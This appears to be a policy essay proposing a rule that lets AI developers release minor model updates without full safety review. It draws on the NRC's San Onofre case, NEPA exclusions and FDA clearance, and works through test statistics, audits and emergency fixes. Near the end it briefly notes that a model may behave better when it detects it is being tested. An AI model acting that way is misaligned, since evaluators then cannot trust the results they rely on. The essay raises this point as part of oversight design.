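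Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, concluded for the NRC's staff that the rule was still adequate. A design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected. Edison did not know about the error, so its answers to the eight questions could not reveal it. Edison had a separate duty to check the design, which it should have done before answering the questions.

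The NRC's inspector general was more critical. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the inquiry that Edison should have asked for approval and that the NRC would not have approved the flawed design. NRC inspectors had looked at Edison's answers in 2009 and found no problem, but the inquiry saw "no assurance" that this conclusion was right, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. The inquiry also found that Edison had changed at least 14 calculation methods without mentioning the changes in its screening. The plant submitted six updates to its safety report over ten years, and NRC staff documented a review of only two.

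It is hard to know whether an approval process would have caught the error, because the former official was speaking with hindsight. The case for testing is clearer. Edison's engineers relied on a model of the flow inside the new generators because they could not run them for a year before installing them. An AI developer can test the actual update before release, so it has no good reason to rely on a questionnaire alone. The unread reports also suggest that a public log does little good unless somebody is assigned to read it.

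Dapas and colleagues also found that the wording of one sentence in the industry's guide could lead an operator to compare a new method of calculation with its previous revision instead of the version in the safety report. If an exclusion for model updates referred to "the previous model", a developer could make the same mistake by comparing an update with the last release instead of the last model that had a full safety review.

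Some people suspected that Edison had designed the generators to avoid NRC approval. Dapas and colleagues saw no safety concern in designing a change to stay below the threshold. Their view is reasonable if the threshold measures danger. A developer that adjusts a fine-tune until the model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as before has made the model safer, but one that cuts the training run from 1.1% of the original compute to 0.9% may only have avoided a review.

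In July 2026 the NRC proposed loosening 50.59. The proposal would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, and would let those with an approved program for checking their models make method changes that now need NRC review (Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026)). In late October the NRC finalized a different rule, which *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the same executive order. The changes to 50.59 were therefore still only a proposal at that point.

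### A draft exclusion

Under the draft below, a developer could release an update without a full safety review only if it met every condition.

| Part | Rule | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible changes | The update is on a published list: speed and cost optimizations, bug fixes, prompt edits, and fine-tunes on one named subject | The Forest Service once let officials exempt anything they judged no worse than its listed examples |
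| Reference model | The developer compares the update with one named, dated model that passed a full review, and retests that model every six months | Device creep, and the outdated reviews behind the Macondo well |
| Cap on total change | No dangerous skill rises by more than a fifth of the gap between the reference model's score and the level of concern. Harmful answers rise by at most 1 percentage point. All training since the reference uses at most 1% of its compute | Gas wells approved one at a time, with nobody adding up the emissions |
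| Light screen | The developer tests dangerous skills, safeguards and everyday conduct on the exact version that users will get | Fine-tunes that weakened refusals while benchmark scores held steady |
| Forced full review | A new tool, a new modality (such as speech or images), a new group of users, published weights, a serious incident, or an effect that nobody can explain | Harm from a model whose weights have not changed |
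| Public log | The developer lists every exempt update on the day of release, with its category, reference model and scores | Agencies rarely tell anyone when they use an exclusion |
| Random audits | An outside body picks one exempt update in ten for a full review | San Onofre, where inspectors reviewed the paperwork and missed the problem |
| Automatic expiry | The exclusion lapses after a year unless the audits support renewing it | The offshore drilling exclusion, which stayed the same for about 24 years |

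The numbers are starting points. No published evidence shows that a fifth is better than a tenth, and a developer with a poor record should get stricter ones. The structure matters more, especially the combination of a fixed reference model with a cap on total change. The EU's exemption for similar models also has a reference model but leaves the developer to decide what counts as a minor increase.

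Before excluding a category of updates from full review, the developer should run both the light screen and a full review on a few dozen updates of that kind. If the full reviews keep finding problems that the screen missed, the category isn't ready to be excluded.

### How much testing the cap needs

Suppose the reference model scores 50 on a hacking test and the level of concern is 60. The cap is then a fifth of 10, or 2 points. If a later reference model scores 58, the cap falls to 0.4 points, so practically every update will need a full review. This is the NRC's shrinking allowance, but measured from a fixed point. If each update could instead use up a fifth of the gap left by the one before, ten updates would take the score from 50 to 58.9:

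60 − 10 × 0.8^10 ≈ 58.9

The developer also has to show that a low score isn't just luck. Suppose that chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that the developer has measured the reference model precisely, and that it must be 95% confident that the true increase is below 2 points. With one run of the test, the update would have to score at least 0.47 points below the reference model (2 − 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ −0.47). An update that changed nothing would pass 38% of the time. It would pass a screen covering four dangerous skills only 2% of the time, too rarely for the exclusion to be useful.

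Averaging nine runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The update may then score up to 1.18 points above the reference and still pass. An unchanged model passes all four tests about 96% of the time, while a model that has really gained 2 points in a skill passes that skill's test 5% of the time.

If the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, this takes about 10,000 answers per skill. At one cent per answer, testing four skills would cost $400 per update. Hacking tasks that take a model several hours cost far more, so the developer might have to accept a less precise test for those and send more updates to full review.

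### Three updates

For example, the developer might have three updates to release four months after the full review of its reference model. That model scored 50 on the hacking test and answered 2% of harmful requests.

The first is a *speed optimization*. The developer stores the weights with fewer digits, so the model runs twice as fast. The change involves no training or new tools, and it is on the list. But a faster model can make more attempts at a hacking task in an hour, so the testers give both versions the same amount of time. The faster one scores 51.1, just within the 1.18-point increase that the screen allows. If the testers had given both versions the same number of attempts instead, they might have seen no increase.

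The second is a *narrow fine-tune for medical coding*, which means assigning standard billing codes to diagnoses and treatments. The developer uses 20,000 examples and a tiny fraction of the original compute. Staff paste in the text they want coded, so the model gets no access to hospital records. Its dangerous skills barely change, but it now answers 9% of harmful requests, so the update fails. This result is plausible because researchers have found that harmless training data can weaken refusals.

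The developer mixes safety examples into the training data and tries again. The model answers 2.4% of 5,000 new requests, and the update passes. The draft should allow only one retry, with new requests. An update at the edge of the cap has a 5% chance of passing by luck, but ten tries would raise that chance to 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The log should also include the failed attempt.

The third is a *minor version* that has had more reinforcement learning and can now browse the web and run code. More reinforcement learning isn't on the list, the training used 6% of the reference model's compute, and new tools require a full review anyway. The developer can determine this in a few minutes without running a test.

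| Step | Speed optimization | Medical coding fine-tune | Minor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training since the reference | None | Far below 1% | 6% |
| New access or serious incident? | No | No | Yes, a browser and code |
| Hacking score (reference: 50) | 51.1 | 50.2 | Left to the full review |
| Harmful answers (reference: 2%) | 2.1% | 9%, then 2.4% | Left to the full review |
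| Decision | Exempt | Exempt after a repair | Full review |

The developer can't avoid the review by splitting the minor version into smaller updates. It could release the reinforcement learning in six rounds of 1% each, but none would be on the list, and every round after the first would also exceed the compute limit. Adding the browser separately wouldn't avoid review either, because a new tool always requires one. If the minor version passes its full review, it becomes the new reference model. Reviewers can reuse the parts of the old review that still apply, so the new one may take less than the full four weeks.

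### Who should classify an update?

An obvious objection is that developers would be judging their own updates. They know their models best and can decide within hours, but they also want to release the updates. Self-assessment can go wrong even without bad faith, as it did at San Onofre, where Edison's answers left out changes that it should have mentioned.

A regulator could decide every case instead, as the FDA does under 510(k). This would remove the conflict of interest, but the regulator could still make mistakes. About one in nine devices in the larger study were later recalled, although the FDA had cleared them all. Companies didn't clear a comparable group of devices themselves, so the recall rate doesn't measure how much difference the FDA's decisions made. A regulator would also need staff who can judge an update in days. The NRC had specialists and aimed to read safety-report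 updates within 90 days, but it took a year or more to read some of them.

An outside auditor is faster to hire and easier to replace, but one that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for the regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund that developers contribute to.

The work can also be divided between the developer and a regulator or outside auditor. Writing the list, setting the level of concern and accepting the reference model require most of the judgment in the draft. These decisions are infrequent, so the regulator or auditor could make them without holding up releases. The developer would then classify each update, which takes no judgment for the minor version above. When classification does require judgment, as with "an effect that nobody can explain", the developer should have to ask the auditor.

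An auditor then checks a random sample of the updates the developer exempted. Suppose the developer exempts 200 updates a year and the auditor picks 20. If ten of the 200 materially raised risk, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one of them. If only one did, the chance is 10%. Audits are therefore good at exposing an overly broad category or a careless developer, but they will probably miss a single disastrous update. The penalty for misclassifying an update should therefore be loss of the exclusion for some time, which would set a busy developer back more than a small fine.

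No existing law sets up an exclusion for model updates. New York's new office for frontier AI may be able to write part of one into its rules, and some developers already give outside assessors the kind of access that auditors would need.

### If the exemption becomes the normal route

Over 95% of NEPA analyses are categorical exclusions, and most AI updates might well be excluded from full review too. This is fine if most updates really are minor. But full reviews could become so rare that a company loses the people who know how to do them, or comes to see each one as an obstacle.

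The audits set a minimum workload of twenty full reviews a year, in addition to those for new models. At four weeks each, the audits keep one or two reviews under way at all times. That is a lot of work, but a tenth of what 200 full reviews would take.

Pressure to widen the list is harder to resist. Scarlett tells federal agencies that experience with an exclusion may justify removing a numerical limit, and the NRC has relaxed 50.59 once and proposes to do so again. Under the draft, a developer could raise a limit only after full reviews of updates that exceed it. At 20 audits a year, it takes three years to collect 60 clean reviews, and by then the models and training methods will have changed. A developer that wants to raise the limit sooner can pay for more reviews.

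### Urgent fixes

A review can also delay a safety fix. If users discover that a phrase makes a model explain how to build a bomb, even a two-day screen leaves the flaw open for too long.

The safest urgent fix is often to return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when a GPT-4o update made the model too flattering, or to switch off a tool. A developer should be able to do either immediately, without testing, unless the earlier version has a serious flaw. New fixes are riskier because even a few lines of instructions can do harm, as they did with Grok.

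An emergency provision could therefore let a developer release a new fix immediately on four conditions. First, the developer would name the harm it is trying to stop, and a senior person outside the product team would sign the decision. Second, the developer would run the light screen within two days. Third, if the change would normally need a full review, it would complete that review within 30 days or withdraw the fix. Fourth, it would log the fix the same day, though until the flaw is closed, only the auditor need see details that would help attackers.

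Developers could abuse the emergency exception by calling ordinary updates urgent. Requiring them to finish the review afterward removes most of the benefit, because an emergency release only postpones the work. The auditor should also check every emergency release, rather than one in ten. A developer that has one every week either has serious problems with its models or is labeling ordinary updates as emergencies.

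### Testing every update instead

If automated tests are cheap enough to run on every update, a developer may not need an exclusion. It could drop the list of eligible changes, test all updates and use the results to decide which ones need full review. At $400 per update, short tests of four skills on 200 updates a year would cost $80,000, less than one expert's salary.

This argument is half right. Every update, even the smallest, should go through the tests, and the draft already requires this for exempt updates. Testing non-exempt updates early would also be sensible, since reviewers could use a bad result to decide where to look first.

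The other half assumes that the tests catch everything important, but OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test, and a model with a new tool may cause a kind of harm that no test covers yet. The list of eligible changes and the forced full reviews are meant for these cases, where a good score is weak evidence of safety.

How much an exclusion needs beyond the tests depends on how often the tests miss problems that a full review would find. Nobody has published that miss rate for the updates companies actually release. The random audits would provide it, because each audited update goes through both the tests and a full review. If several years of audits found nothing the tests had missed, a developer would have a good case for dropping the list and relying on tests alone for most updates.
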